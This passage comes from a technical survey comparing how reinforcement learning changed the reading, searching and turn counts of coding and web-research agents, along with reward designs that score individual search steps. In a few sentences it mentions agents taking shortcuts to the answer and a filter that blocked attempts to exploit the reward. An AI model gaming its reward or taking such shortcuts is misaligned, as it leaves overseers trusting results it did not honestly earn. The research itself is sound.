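where $A_i$ is the advantage of the attempt and $L_i$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in it. Suppose two failed attempts both have an advantage of −1, and one has 40,000 tokens and the other 80,000. Each token of the longer attempt gets half as much negative push. Training therefore does less to discourage each action in a long failure than in a short one. The effect reverses for successes, where each token of a short attempt gets more encouragement. The net effect on length depends on the mix of attempts, and it can change how much an agent reads even if the reading doesn't help.

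Researchers could separate these explanations with a control run that keeps the same tasks and starting model but shuffles the rewards at random among the eight attempts at each task. If reading grew as much in that run, rewarding success could not be the reason. A test that requires no further training would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task in the existing trajectories. If the successful attempts contain more reads before the first edit, outcome rewards were reinforcing reading. This test is weaker than a control run, since the rewards might have reinforced reading only because the attempts with more reading also contained better edits.

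Without such a control, the file count is evidence of growth but not of its cause. Determining whether the agent needed the additional files would also require a comparison with the gold context. A search for a ready-made answer is a less likely explanation for the growth, because Du and colleagues hid the repository's history and withheld the tests during attempts. They did this after seeing agents take such shortcuts.

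### Other runs with more turns

*CodeMidas* (2026) reports a similar increase using a more direct measure, the number of read and search calls before the first edit. The researchers compared an early and a late version of an agent from their training run on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. The count rose by 12.4, from 23.1 to 35.5, while the average attempt grew by 12.8 turns, from 37.3 to 50.1. If each call took one turn, the extra reading and searching before the first edit would account for almost all of the growth in turns, unlike in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run. Checking after the last edit changed little, from 0.80 to 0.96 distinct commands per attempt.

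On ProgramBench, where the task is to build a whole program, the same agent's average fell from 155.1 to 122.8 turns, even though it read and searched more before its first edit on all the benchmarks the researchers tested. Fewer turns therefore don't imply less reading. The later agent could have saved turns elsewhere, for example by planning its code before writing it. The share of edits it had already drafted in its reasoning also rose on ProgramBench.

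The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run with a larger increase in turns. The average rose from 50 to 130 while a filter blocked attempts to exploit the reward. The report presents this as an emerging ability to handle long tasks. That may be right, but the number of turns alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from gathering information.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) published turn counts for several stages of training. They began with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved only 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, fine-tuned it on trajectories from two stronger models, and then trained it by reinforcement learning.

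| Stage | Average turns | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | About 115 | 6.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 93.6 | 57.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 111.2 | 61.4% |

The untrained model and the final agent took almost the same number of turns, but the final agent solved ten times as many tasks. Imitation shortened the attempts, and reinforcement learning then lengthened them again.

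The growth during reinforcement learning seems to have come mainly from testing and editing. Shell commands and text replacements became much more frequent, which Song and colleagues interpret as the agent repeatedly running tests and changing the code. The agent may also have read more, since shell commands can search and print files, but these counts don't show the clear increase in reading before the first edit that *CodeMidas* reports.

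The two stages had different length limits, which complicates the comparison. Song and colleagues removed example trajectories longer than 100 turns from the fine-tuning data, but reinforcement learning allowed up to 150 turns. After reinforcement learning, attempts clustered at 120 to 140 turns. Some of the growth may simply reflect the agent learning that it could continue past 100, which was unusually easy to learn because the harness reported the number of remaining turns after every turn.

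The usual averaging over length can't explain this growth, because Song and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead of by the length of each attempt. They did this so that training wouldn't favour short successes or long failures.

But their reward did give partial credit to some agents that used up their budget without submitting a fix. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ended this way, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests. When these attempts received zero reward, average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Leaving them out of training, as an earlier project had done, also led to a collapse. Song and colleagues therefore submitted the current code automatically when the budget ran out and gave half the usual reward if it passed the tests. An agent that checked a correct fix for too long then lost only half the reward instead of all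 of it, so the growth in turns isn't purely a result of rewarding success.

The code from 24.3% of the unsubmitted attempts already solved the task when tested. These attempts were about one in twenty of all attempts at that stage. In them, the agent had finished the job but kept checking, much like the agent in Bostrom's example that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The further checks were needless only in hindsight, because the agent couldn't see the tests that decided its reward. The agent already did this at the start of reinforcement learning, so the habit probably came from earlier training.

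A later experiment suggests that the final agent still took more turns than it needed. Song and colleagues gave it tools like those in a code editor, which can jump to a function's definition or list the places that use it. They then fine-tuned it on examples of stronger models using these tools. The average attempt fell from 111.2 to 91.7 turns, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%. As they point out, the additional fine-tuning may have saved some turns independently of the tools. An agent with only the old tools may also have needed some of the roughly 20 turns saved.

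### Runs with fewer turns or tokens

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes attempts shorter. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after training, the median number of steps on the 113 tasks of a benchmark called DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, it fell from 102 to 78. The trained agent also solved some tasks that the original model had failed. The drops in step count are the largest among the coding runs described here, but the amount the agent read could have risen or fallen.

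An agent can save steps without reading less by making several tool calls at once. The agents in *CUA-Gym* (2026), which operate desktop software by clicking and typing, learned to do this during reinforcement learning. They went from about one call per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, while their trajectories became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance. The DeepSWE agent would have needed about 1.5 calls per step to make as many calls in 98 steps as it had made in 150, so we can't tell from its step count whether it gathered less information.

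Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *FC-SWE* that token use fell after training. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways. The baseline used the group-relative method described earlier. The new method, FC-SWE, also gave the agent a second attempt after each failure, with the failed fix and the test output in its prompt. On first attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, the original model used an estimated 2.36 million tokens per task, the baseline agent 1.96 million and the FC-SWE agent 1.89 million. Both trained agents solved more tasks than the original model.

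Total tokens grow faster than the number of turns, so a modest fall in turns could explain much of the difference. Shorter tool outputs or fewer wasted turns near the limit would also reduce the total. The result is evidence that training doesn't always make attempts use more tokens, but it is weak evidence that the agent opened fewer files.

In steps 61 to 70 of training, FC-SWE averaged 62.0 turns with a tool call per attempt, compared with 60.4 for the baseline. FC-SWE attempts contained fewer generated tokens, 16,200 compared with 17,800. These averages compare the two agents late in training and don't measure growth from the start. Only the FC-SWE average includes second attempts, which occur only after a failure and so involve harder tasks on average. Second attempts also start with test output that the agent would otherwise have had to produce itself. The harder tasks could raise the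 number of turns and the test output could lower it, so the small difference doesn't show that either method encourages more information gathering.

None of these coding runs shows a fall in file reads over the course of reinforcement learning. The closest result, from *SWE-Trail* (2026), compares two finished models trained on different collections of trajectories. One made 16.41 repeated file reads per attempt on a multilingual benchmark, and the other made 14.89. The second also took fewer actions overall, so repeated reads made up about 19% of actions for both. These counts include rereads after an edit, when the file's contents may have changed, so not all repeated reads are duplicates.

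Training can also change how an agent searches. *CodeScout* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to find the code relevant to an issue. The agents began with a broad range of shell commands and ended up relying on very few. They may have found the best commands for the task, or they may have settled into a fixed habit. Testing them without their preferred commands would help distinguish these explanations.

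### When tool use collapses

In a separate run, Du and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 449 tasks in the OpenHands harness, and the agent stopped gathering information. It averaged 18.9 turns per attempt over the first five of 29 recorded steps and 0.96 over the last five. The training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and the validation reward from 0.230 to 0.014.

The agent lost the ability to run commands while it was still writing them. In a typical late attempt, it wrote a single message containing the shell commands it apparently intended to run, but as code blocks in ordinary text. The harness runs only commands sent as properly formatted tool calls, so none of them ran. The average turn had grown from 650 to 2,397 tokens because the agent was putting everything into one long message.

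In this case, the agent could no longer open or edit any file. Almost all attempts failed, which left most groups with advantages of zero. Meanwhile, a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model had grown large enough to dominate the updates. Zou and colleagues describe a different trap, in which an agent keeps asking uninformative questions because it uses the answers poorly.

It isn't clear what started the collapse. Turns fell from 9.0 to 1.0 between steps 17 and 25, while fewer than 2% of attempts failed because of environment setup problems. At step 22, the token probabilities recorded during the attempts also differed by an unusually large amount from those the trainer calculated afterwards. This mismatch could have contributed to the collapse or resulted from it. A language model drafted this diagnosis, and Du and colleagues checked its claims against the raw trajectories.

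Liufu and colleagues saw an even faster collapse in a variant of their method that gave a failed first attempt credit if the second attempt succeeded. When they removed the penalties for invalid tool calls and badly formatted reasoning from this variant, the success rate in training fell from 76.6% at step 28 to 2.3% at step 31. They didn't remove the penalties under their normal rewards, so it is unclear whether the main method depends on them as much. Both main runs included the penalties, so the agents learned from feedback on individual messages as well as from final success.

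A software fault can also cause a sudden lack of tool calls. In another run by Du and colleagues, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the program that interprets tool calls was incompatible with the model. The turn count looked the same as in the collapsed run, and the researchers found the cause only by reading the trajectories.

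## Training records of search and research agents

Outcome rewards could affect research agents differently from coding agents, because research agents can answer some questions from memory. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on research, coding and a third kind of work, with nearly identical settings. Each attempt earned a 1 or a 0 for its final result, with no penalty for length.

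### Longer responses in three domains

In the software run, the agent fixed bugs using only a shell. In the web research run, it answered hard questions by searching Google and reading pages. In the general tool use run, it carried out everyday instructions, such as moving money between accounts, in simulated applications. All figures below are approximate.

| Domain | Success rate at start | At end | Highest | Mean response length at start | At end |
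| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 11% | 43% | 60% | 13,000 tokens | 33,000 tokens |
| Web research | 22% | 52% | 65% | Under 3,000 | 40,000 |
| General tool use | 48% | 55% | 70% | 1,000 | Over 5,000 |

Luo and colleagues write that length grew because the coding agent learned to investigate more before editing, the research agent learned to read more pages instead of replying from the first search result, and the third agent learned to probe each application's state. But they give no counts of turns, searches or pages, so these explanations are interpretations of the length curves.

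The paper also doesn't define response length. Its software passes each attempt to the trainer as a prompt and a response, with a mask marking which tokens the agent wrote. The recorded response probably includes tool output, since a response containing only the agent's tokens would hardly need such a mask. The plotted length may include tool output too.

The definition of response length matters most for web research. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) assume about 10,000 tokens per page when estimating costs for the same kind of page-reading tool. If response length includes tool output and the agent receives whole pages, reading four pages could explain the entire increase. The average attempt at the start would then have been too short to contain one full page, which fits the description of an agent that replied from its search results. If response length excludes tool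 output, the agent itself wrote about 37,000 more tokens, which it could have done without opening more pages. The first interpretation is more plausible, so the record is moderate evidence that the research agent gathered more information.

The evidence is weaker for coding and general tool use. The coding agent used its shell for reading, editing and testing, and in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, most of the added turns were probably not spent opening new files before the first edit. In general tool use, a call can change an account instead of inspecting it, so a longer chain of calls may involve more work without more investigation.

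Response length and success rate also grew in very different proportions. The coding agent's success rate nearly quadrupled while its responses became 2.5 times as long. In general tool use, responses became five times as long while the success rate rose by about 7 percentage points. That gain is uncertain because each training step covered only 16 tasks, so the success rate could easily move by ten points depending on which tasks came up. The true gain could be much larger or smaller, so these figures don't establish that most of the extra calls were unnecessary.

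### A direct count of tool calls

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) counted tool calls during training, which is better evidence than response length. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions by searching the live web, without first fine-tuning it on example trajectories. The agent could make at most ten tool calls per attempt. Its reward was −1 if the format was wrong, and otherwise a score for how well the words of its answer matched the reference answer.

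As the average score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, the number of tool calls also rose, both for simple questions and for those that combine several facts. After step 34, the number of calls kept rising only for the hardest questions, which combine four facts. A fixed habit of making more calls would have affected all the groups alike, so it seems more likely that the agent learned to adjust the number of calls to what the question requires. This doesn't establish that each additional call was necessary.

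The choice of questions made searching unusually likely to earn credit. Zheng and colleagues removed every question that the untrained model answered correctly without tools in any of ten tries, so $p_0$, the success rate without the search, was close to zero. Three-quarters of the remaining questions came from collections designed to require several linked facts. The theory predicts an increase in searching under these conditions.

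The number of tool calls probably understates how much the system read. When the agent opens a page, a second model reads it in segments, decides after each one whether to continue, and returns only the relevant information. One call can therefore cover several pages of text.

Some of the added calls were checks. In one of the paper's examples, the agent found the correct answer with its first call and then made more calls to verify it. Those calls were unnecessary only in hindsight, and we can't tell from this example how often this happened.

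### Fewer calls for each correct answer

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, report a fall in tool calls. They started from Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model already trained for web research, and fine-tuned it on successful trajectories from several models. They chose the shortest successful trajectory for each question and removed trajectories with repeated or nearly identical searches. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct but badly formatted one, and 0 otherwise.

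They tested the agent before and after reinforcement learning on BrowseComp and on a Chinese benchmark of the same type, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Measure | BrowseComp-ZH before | After | BrowseComp before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls per correct answer | 28.09 | 24.01 | 40.03 | 37.12 |
| Questions finished within the limits | 67.6% | 72.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Questions answered correctly | 55.4% | 57.6% | 45.5% | 47.0% |

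The average number of calls per correct answer fell by 15% on the Chinese set and 7% on the English one. These figures probably understate the fall, because the agent did not answer exactly the same questions correctly before and after training, and the newly solved ones are likely to be hard questions that take many calls. Response length also fell steadily during training while the reward rose.

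This is good evidence that the trained agent needed fewer calls to succeed, but weaker evidence that the earlier agent had been making needless ones, because an agent that writes poor queries may need 40 calls to find what a better one finds in 37. Lin and colleagues credit both fewer redundant calls and better-targeted searches, but they don't break down the calls to separate the two.

*KARL* (2026), another project that trained search agents by reinforcement learning, also reports shorter trajectories after training.

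### Loops that training removed

Qu and colleagues found clearer evidence of needless searching, and training removed much of it. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 68,231 successful trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch. When the resulting agent failed, it was often because it kept repeating a query or returning to the same page until it ran out of space. During reinforcement learning, the agent searched a fixed local collection of about 32 million web pages, so repeating a query was very unlikely to turn up anything new.

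The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The loops became rarer even though the reward included no penalty for length or repetition.

| Measure | Start of training | After 420 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reward | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Mean response length | 18,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
| Mean turns | 30 | 24 |
| Attempts cut off for length | 28% | 2% |

Almost all of the fall in average length seems to come from fewer attempts reaching the limit. At the start, the limit was about 32,000 tokens. If 28% of attempts were that long, the rest must have averaged about 12,600 tokens to give an overall mean of 18,000. By the end, the attempts that finished averaged between 11,000 and 12,000 tokens, only slightly fewer than before.

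Based on the same figures, about half of the improvement in reward appears to have come from more attempts finishing within the limit. Assuming that every attempt cut off by the limit failed, the attempts that finished succeeded 58% of the time at the start and 71% at the end. If that rate had stayed at 58%, the mean reward would have risen only to about 0.57.

Outcome rewards could remove these loops because the loops caused failures. An attempt that ended in a loop ran out of space before it gave an answer, so it received a negative advantage whenever another attempt at the same question succeeded. A single irrelevant read, such as the licence file in the earlier example, does not make an attempt fail in this way.

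The cause of the loops is unclear. Qu and colleagues had removed example trajectories that repeated the same call more than three times, and the remaining examples averaged only 8.7 turns. All of the remaining examples succeeded, so the agent may have learned little from them about what to do when a search keeps failing.

### A fall followed by a rise

In *LiteResearcher*, tool calls and total tokens dropped sharply in the first stage of training, then increased in the second, which Qu and colleagues began at step 220. The number of pages the agent opened per attempt rose almost steadily, and each search call contained more queries. The table above compares only the start with step 420. Its figures are compatible with a fall followed by a smaller rise, but the paper doesn't say whether they come from the same run as the figures for the two stages.

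Several conditions changed at step 220:

| Condition | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum response length | 32,000 tokens | 48,000 tokens |
| Maximum turns | 40 | 60 |
| Sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Training questions | 10,398 | 16,199, with more varied subjects and higher difficulty |

Any of these could have increased searching. The agent also opened more pages on GAIA, a separate benchmark of questions for AI assistants, so the increase wasn't only a direct response to harder training questions. But training on those questions could have taught the agent a habit of opening more pages, which it then used on GAIA.

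The extra searching may have helped, since accuracy on GAIA had levelled off at 64.7% in the first stage and reached 68.3% in the second. But the agent also trained for longer on new questions, so it could have improved without opening more pages.

Counting turns would miss many of the searches and page requests in this run. During reinforcement learning, the agents issued a total of 45.8 million search queries and 27.4 million page requests. Assuming about 700 steps with 1,024 attempts each, that is roughly 64 queries and 38 page requests per attempt. Their sum, about 100, exceeds even the second stage's limit of 60 turns, so many turns must have contained several requests.

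One of the trained agent's trajectories on BrowseComp shows how hard it is to tell how much of this searching was needed. The agent had to identify an author from six clues, including a recurring childhood nightmare about a wolf. It noted in its first turn that the nightmare was the most distinctive clue, but it spent most of the attempt combining the more common clues and rejecting more than 20 candidates, including Stephen King and J. K. Rowling. It didn't search for an interview that mentioned the nightmare until turn 113, and that search led it to Melissa Marr. It used the remaining turns, up to turn 140, to confirm the other five clues.

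Most of the first 112 turns were a detour, meaning exploration that was reasonable when the agent tried it but proved unnecessary. In the later turns, the agent checked its answer and did not change it. It made 35 searches and 47 page visits in total, and earned the same reward as it would have by searching directly for the nightmare.

*WebAgent-R1* (2025), a project that trained agents to operate websites, also reports curves that change direction during training, so comparing only the first and last steps can miss much of what happened in between.

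### When searching stops altogether

*MultiAgent-OPD*, which studies several agents working together, reports that searching stopped completely when the agent responsible for it was trained with outcome rewards. The share of workflows without a search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% by step 400.

The formula given earlier allows a change this fast. Its factor $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of attempts that search, is about 0.005 when 99.5% of attempts search and 0.25 when half do, which is 50 times as large. If workflows without a search begin to earn slightly higher rewards, the shift away from searching can be almost unnoticeable at first and then accelerate.

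The formula doesn't explain why the change began. The other agents may have been able to answer from memory, or may have made poor use of the search results, as in the trap that Zou and colleagues describe. The updates could also have become unstable for reasons unrelated to searching. Or the agents may have lost the ability to make valid tool calls, as in Du and colleagues' collapsed run.

Whatever the cause, once no attempt includes a search, group-relative training has nothing to compare and can't reverse the collapse by itself.

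### What separates growth from decline

The runs with enough detail to compare differ in several ways at once.

| Run | Starting model | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Training tasks | Limits per attempt | Reward | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues, three domains | gpt-oss-20b | None in this project | Bug fixes, hard web questions, or everyday tasks in applications | 128,000 tokens; 100 turns for software, 40 otherwise | 1 or 0 | Longer responses |
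| *DeepResearcher* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None reported | Questions the model couldn't answer from memory | 10 tool calls | Word match, or −1 for a wrong format | More calls |
| *QuarkMedSearch* | Tongyi DeepResearch | Shortest successful trajectories | Medical and general questions of moderate difficulty for the agent | 128,000 tokens | 1, 0.8 or 0 | Fewer calls per correct answer |
| *LiteResearcher*, first stage | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 68,231 successful trajectories | Questions solved in one to seven of eight tries | 32,000 tokens, 40 turns | 1 or 0 | Fewer calls |
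| *LiteResearcher*, second stage | First-stage agent | Same | More varied and harder questions, filtered the same way | 48,000 tokens, 60 turns | 1 or 0 | More calls |

The size of the starting model doesn't explain the direction of change during training. Searching fell in agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, while calls or response length rose in agents with 7 billion and 20 billion.

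Differences in fine-tuning match the results better. Both agents that began to search less had been fine-tuned on examples of long searches. The agents in the first two rows had not, at least in those projects, and the web research agent in *MCP-Universe RL* began with responses of under 3,000 tokens, which left little searching to cut. But the *LiteResearcher* agent searched more in its second stage despite the same fine-tuning, and Song and colleagues' coding agent also took more turns when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can set how much an agent searches at first without determining whether it will then search more or less.

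Task difficulty also doesn't fully account for changes in the amount of searching. Harder questions accompanied more searching in *DeepResearcher* and in the second stage of *LiteResearcher*. The questions in *QuarkMedSearch* were also hard, and Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 27.2 tool calls on a sample of 500 of them, close to its average of 32.3 on BrowseComp. Yet further training reduced the number of calls.

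The best single explanation for whether agents search more or less during training is how often the limits cut their attempts off. At the start of reinforcement learning, 28% of attempts in *LiteResearcher* ran out of space. In *QuarkMedSearch*, an agent tested just before reinforcement learning failed to finish 32% of the Chinese questions and 42% of the English ones within the limits. When many attempts hit the limits, an agent that reaches the answer sooner fails less often, so outcome rewards favour shorter searches. By contrast, the three agents in *MCP-Universe RL* began with responses that used at most about a tenth of the available tokens. The *LiteResearcher* agent began to search more after the limits had been raised and few attempts still reached them.

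*DeepResearcher* is consistent with this explanation despite its seemingly strict limit of ten calls. Its hardest questions combined four facts, so many attempts could probably finish in fewer than ten calls. Song and colleagues' coding agent came to take more turns even though it often ran out of budget early on, but partial credit for unsubmitted fixes reduced the penalty for running out.

The rewards in the table are too similar to explain the opposite trends, since all of them depend mainly on the final answer and none penalizes searching. A less visible difference is how the trainer averages over length. *QuarkMedSearch* gives every token in a batch equal weight, whereas averaging within each attempt first would give less weight to each token in a long failure. This could have contributed to the shorter responses.

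Other projects reward more than the final answer, which makes their training records harder to use as evidence about outcome rewards. A change in how these agents search could be a direct response to the reward for process. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for scientific literature with a reward that also covered its planning and use of evidence. On its test of research synthesis, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.13 to 0.73 and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 0.76, so most of the improvement came from imitation. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) also combined outcome and process rewards, with the stated aim of making the agent search more on complex tasks.

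It is uncertain how much the limits mattered, because the agents that often reached them were also the ones fine-tuned on long searches. The second stage of *LiteResearcher* provides some evidence because it changed the limits and kept the fine-tuning the same, but it also changed the questions and the sampling temperature. A cleaner test would train the same fine-tuned agent twice on the same questions, once with a limit it often reaches and once with a limit it almost never reaches. If the agent came to search less only under the tighter limit, fine-tuning could not explain the difference.

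## Experiments with different rewards for search

Researchers can test how much of an agent's searching comes from its reward by training one model on one set of questions with different rewards. Training records don't show this because each run had its own model, questions and limits. Most experiments of this kind use factual questions with short answers, where it is easier to judge whether a search was necessary than when an agent is fixing a bug.

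### Outcomes, steps and charges

The usual baseline is Search-R1, a training method from 2025 in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and some versions add a small reward for following the required format. Every search in an attempt shares the credit or blame for the answer, as in the outcome-reward runs described earlier.

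Other methods reward individual steps, such as a search that finds a fact the question requires. These methods need a way to judge each step, usually a second language model or a list of useful facts prepared before training. Developers can also penalize the agent for each search or token. A fixed penalty is simple to apply, but it is the same whether or not the search was necessary.

A trainer that scores individual steps can combine the scores into one reward for the whole attempt or give each step its own advantage. With a combined reward, the agent learns only whether the whole attempt was better or worse than the others.

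### Scoring each decision to search

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores every decision to search or not, then pools the scores. The agent writes its attempt as a series of marked steps, each containing some reasoning, a conclusion and sometimes a search with its results. A program can't easily separate the steps in Search-R1's format, because one block of reasoning often finishes one step and begins the next, and facts recalled from memory have no label.

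When a step includes a search, the trainer gives the query to the same model as a standalone question, without the search results. A second language model compares the answer with the conclusion the agent reached after searching. If they mean the same thing, the step counts as over-search, which is searching for what the model already knows or has. When a step has no search, another model checks its reasoning and conclusion. If either contains an error, the step counts as under-search, which is failing to search for what the agent lacks.

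The reward for an attempt $T$ is

$$R(T) = A(1-\lambda_f) + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\, \frac{N_{\text{corr}}}{N}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $F$ is 1 if the format is. $N$ is the number of steps and $N_{\text{corr}}$ the number that are neither over-search nor under-search. In the main experiments, $\lambda_f$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_p$ is 0.4. The last term is the process bonus, and it is zero unless both the answer and the format are correct.

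Suppose the question is which director was born beside the longer river, the director of *Inception* or of *Amélie*. Here is an invented attempt to answer it.

| Step | What the agent does | What the check finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recalls that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception* and was born in London, on the Thames | Correct | Good |
| 2 | Searches for the director of *Amélie* and concludes that it was Jean-Pierre Jeunet | The model gives the same name without searching | Over-search |
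| 3 | Searches for Jeunet's birthplace and concludes that it was Roanne | Without searching, the model says Paris | Good |
| 4 | Recalls that Roanne is on the Rhône | Wrong, it is on the Loire | Under-search |
| 5 | Recalls that the Rhône is longer than the Thames | Correct | Good |

The agent answers "Jeunet", which is right because the Loire is also longer than the Thames. Three of the five steps are good, so the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 3/5 = 1.24. Recalling Jeunet's name instead of searching for it would have raised the reward to 1.32. A wrong final answer would have earned 0.2 for the format, however good the steps were.

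### What the bonus changed

Wu and colleagues trained six pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair had the same model, questions and step format, but only one received a process bonus. Some pairs used group-relative training and others used PPO, which estimates advantages with a second trained network instead of comparing attempts at the same question. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

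| Model and training method | Accuracy without → with bonus | Over-search, share of searches | Under-search, share of steps without a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, group-relative | 61.2% → 67.2% | 5.2% → 2.3% | 43.3% → 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PPO | 53.3% → 64.5% | 7.6% → 6.2% | 33.9% → 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, group-relative | 58.5% → 64.4% | 8.4% → 4.1% | 52.1% → 33.2% |
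| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO | 59.3% → 64.1% | 6.1% → 4.9% | 47.5% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 60.3% → 65.4% | 3.8% → 3.2% | 44.0% → 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PPO | 56.4% → 64.8% | 7.3% → 6.0% | 57.6% → 49.7% |

The bonus raised accuracy in all six pairs, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The new format explains little of this, since adding it to Search-R1 without the bonus raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.2%. However, the two agents in a pair may have trained for different lengths of time, because Wu and colleagues tested the last stable version of any run that became unstable.

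The fall in over-search is much smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract compares the best agent's 2.3% with more than 27% in earlier work, which used different agents and a different way of detecting over-search. In the matched pairs, the agents without the bonus over-searched in only 4% to 8% of their searches, but between a third and more than half of their steps without a search contained an error. By this measure, the agents trained with outcome rewards under-searched much more often than they over-searched.

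The most informative experiment rewarded only one half of the behaviour at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and PPO.

| Process bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| For avoiding over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| For avoiding under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| For both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from discouraging errors in steps without a search. Discouraging needless searches alone didn't help, and the agent became slightly worse at searching when it needed to. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the results don't change smoothly with the size of the bonus. Accuracy was 59.6% with $\lambda_p$ at 0.2, 64.1% at 0.4 and 62.5% at 0.6.

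The agent also made fewer searches than Search-R1 with the same model and training method, 1.75 per question compared with 2.45. If about 6% of Search-R1's searches were over-searches, removing them all would cut only 0.15 searches per question, about a fifth of the difference. The rest of the reduction must have come from searches that the detector would not have flagged as over-searches.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The question asks where the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. The baseline agent ignored the name in brackets, found three other artists with songs called "Slow Down" and looked up each one's birthplace. The agent trained with the bonus used the name and made a single search. The detector flagged the baseline's search for Selena Gomez's birthplace because the model could already answer that without searching. It would not have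 flagged an equally irrelevant search about a singer unknown to the model.

The detector therefore tests whether the model could answer a query from memory, not whether the question required that query. It would miss a duplicate search for an obscure fact, because the model is given the query without the earlier results. It also flags a search that confirms a correct but uncertain memory, even though such a search can be well worth making. A manual review of 200 attempts agreed with the over-search labels 98.3% of the time and with the under-search labels 95.6%. This supports the labels, but the over-search rate still doesn't measure all needless searching.

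### Credit for what a search finds

Some methods score a search by the information it returns. StepSearch, another method from 2025, rewards a search if its results bring the agent closer to the documents that the question requires than any earlier search did. It penalizes a search for returning documents that the agent has already retrieved. This penalty catches duplicate searches for obscure facts, which HiPRAG's detector misses.

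Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, measure progress with a graph. Before training, they build a small graph of people, places and other entities for each question and mark the answer. An entity that is $d$ links from the answer is worth $2^{-d}$. If the question is where the director of *Inception* was born, London is worth 1, Christopher Nolan 0.5 and *Inception* 0.25. If "science fiction" is linked only to *Inception*, it is worth 0.125.

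The agent earns an entity's value when a search first returns it, and again when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning afterwards. Liu and colleagues call this the Graph-Distance Contribution Reward, or GDCR. Their training method, SAPO, standardizes these scores within each attempt, limits them to between −1 and 1, and gives each step the advantage

$$A_t = A_o + \lambda\,|A_o|\,g_t$$

where $A_o$ is the ordinary group-relative advantage, $g_t$ is the standardized score of step $t$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In the earlier example with two successes in eight attempts, the steps of a successful attempt can get anything from +0.87 to +2.60 instead of +1.73, and those of a failed attempt anything from −0.87 to −0.29 instead of −0.58. The graph affects how strongly training responds to a step, but it can't turn blame for a failed attempt into credit.

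Liu and colleagues compared SAPO with outcome-only training on the same 1,000 questions, using Qwen3-8B. They also removed parts of the graph reward. All scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Training | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DS | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 19.7 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| SAPO | 22.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 52.4 |
| SAPO, credit for retrieving only | 17.0 | 3.4 | 21.0 | 45.6 |
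| SAPO, credit for mentioning only | 16.6 | 3.5 | 21.0 | 52.4 |
| SAPO, same value at every distance | 18.3 | 2.3 | 22.0 | 35.9 |

These gains are small. The improvement on GAIA is one question out of 103. Oddly, giving credit only for retrieving or only for mentioning did worse than giving no step credit on both BrowseComp sets. The two kinds of credit may work only in combination, but each score comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues deleted 10% of the entities from the training graphs, the score on BrowseComp-ZH fell to 19.4%, slightly below the score from outcome-only training.

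Two other results show that the graph tracks progress. Successful attempts got much closer to the answer in the graph than failed ones, and a step's graph score had a correlation of 0.33 with whether the final answer was correct. But part of this relationship is automatic, because an agent that finds the answer has reached the answer's place in the graph.

### Letting an informed copy judge the steps

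*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to assign credit to each step. For each training question, a stronger model searches the web for evidence that supports the known answer, such as a page showing that a named person held a certain job. Each question has about five of these pieces of evidence, called anchors. The trainer then gives a copy of the agent the anchors and the agent's wrong answer, and calculates how likely the copy would have been to write each step of the failed attempt.

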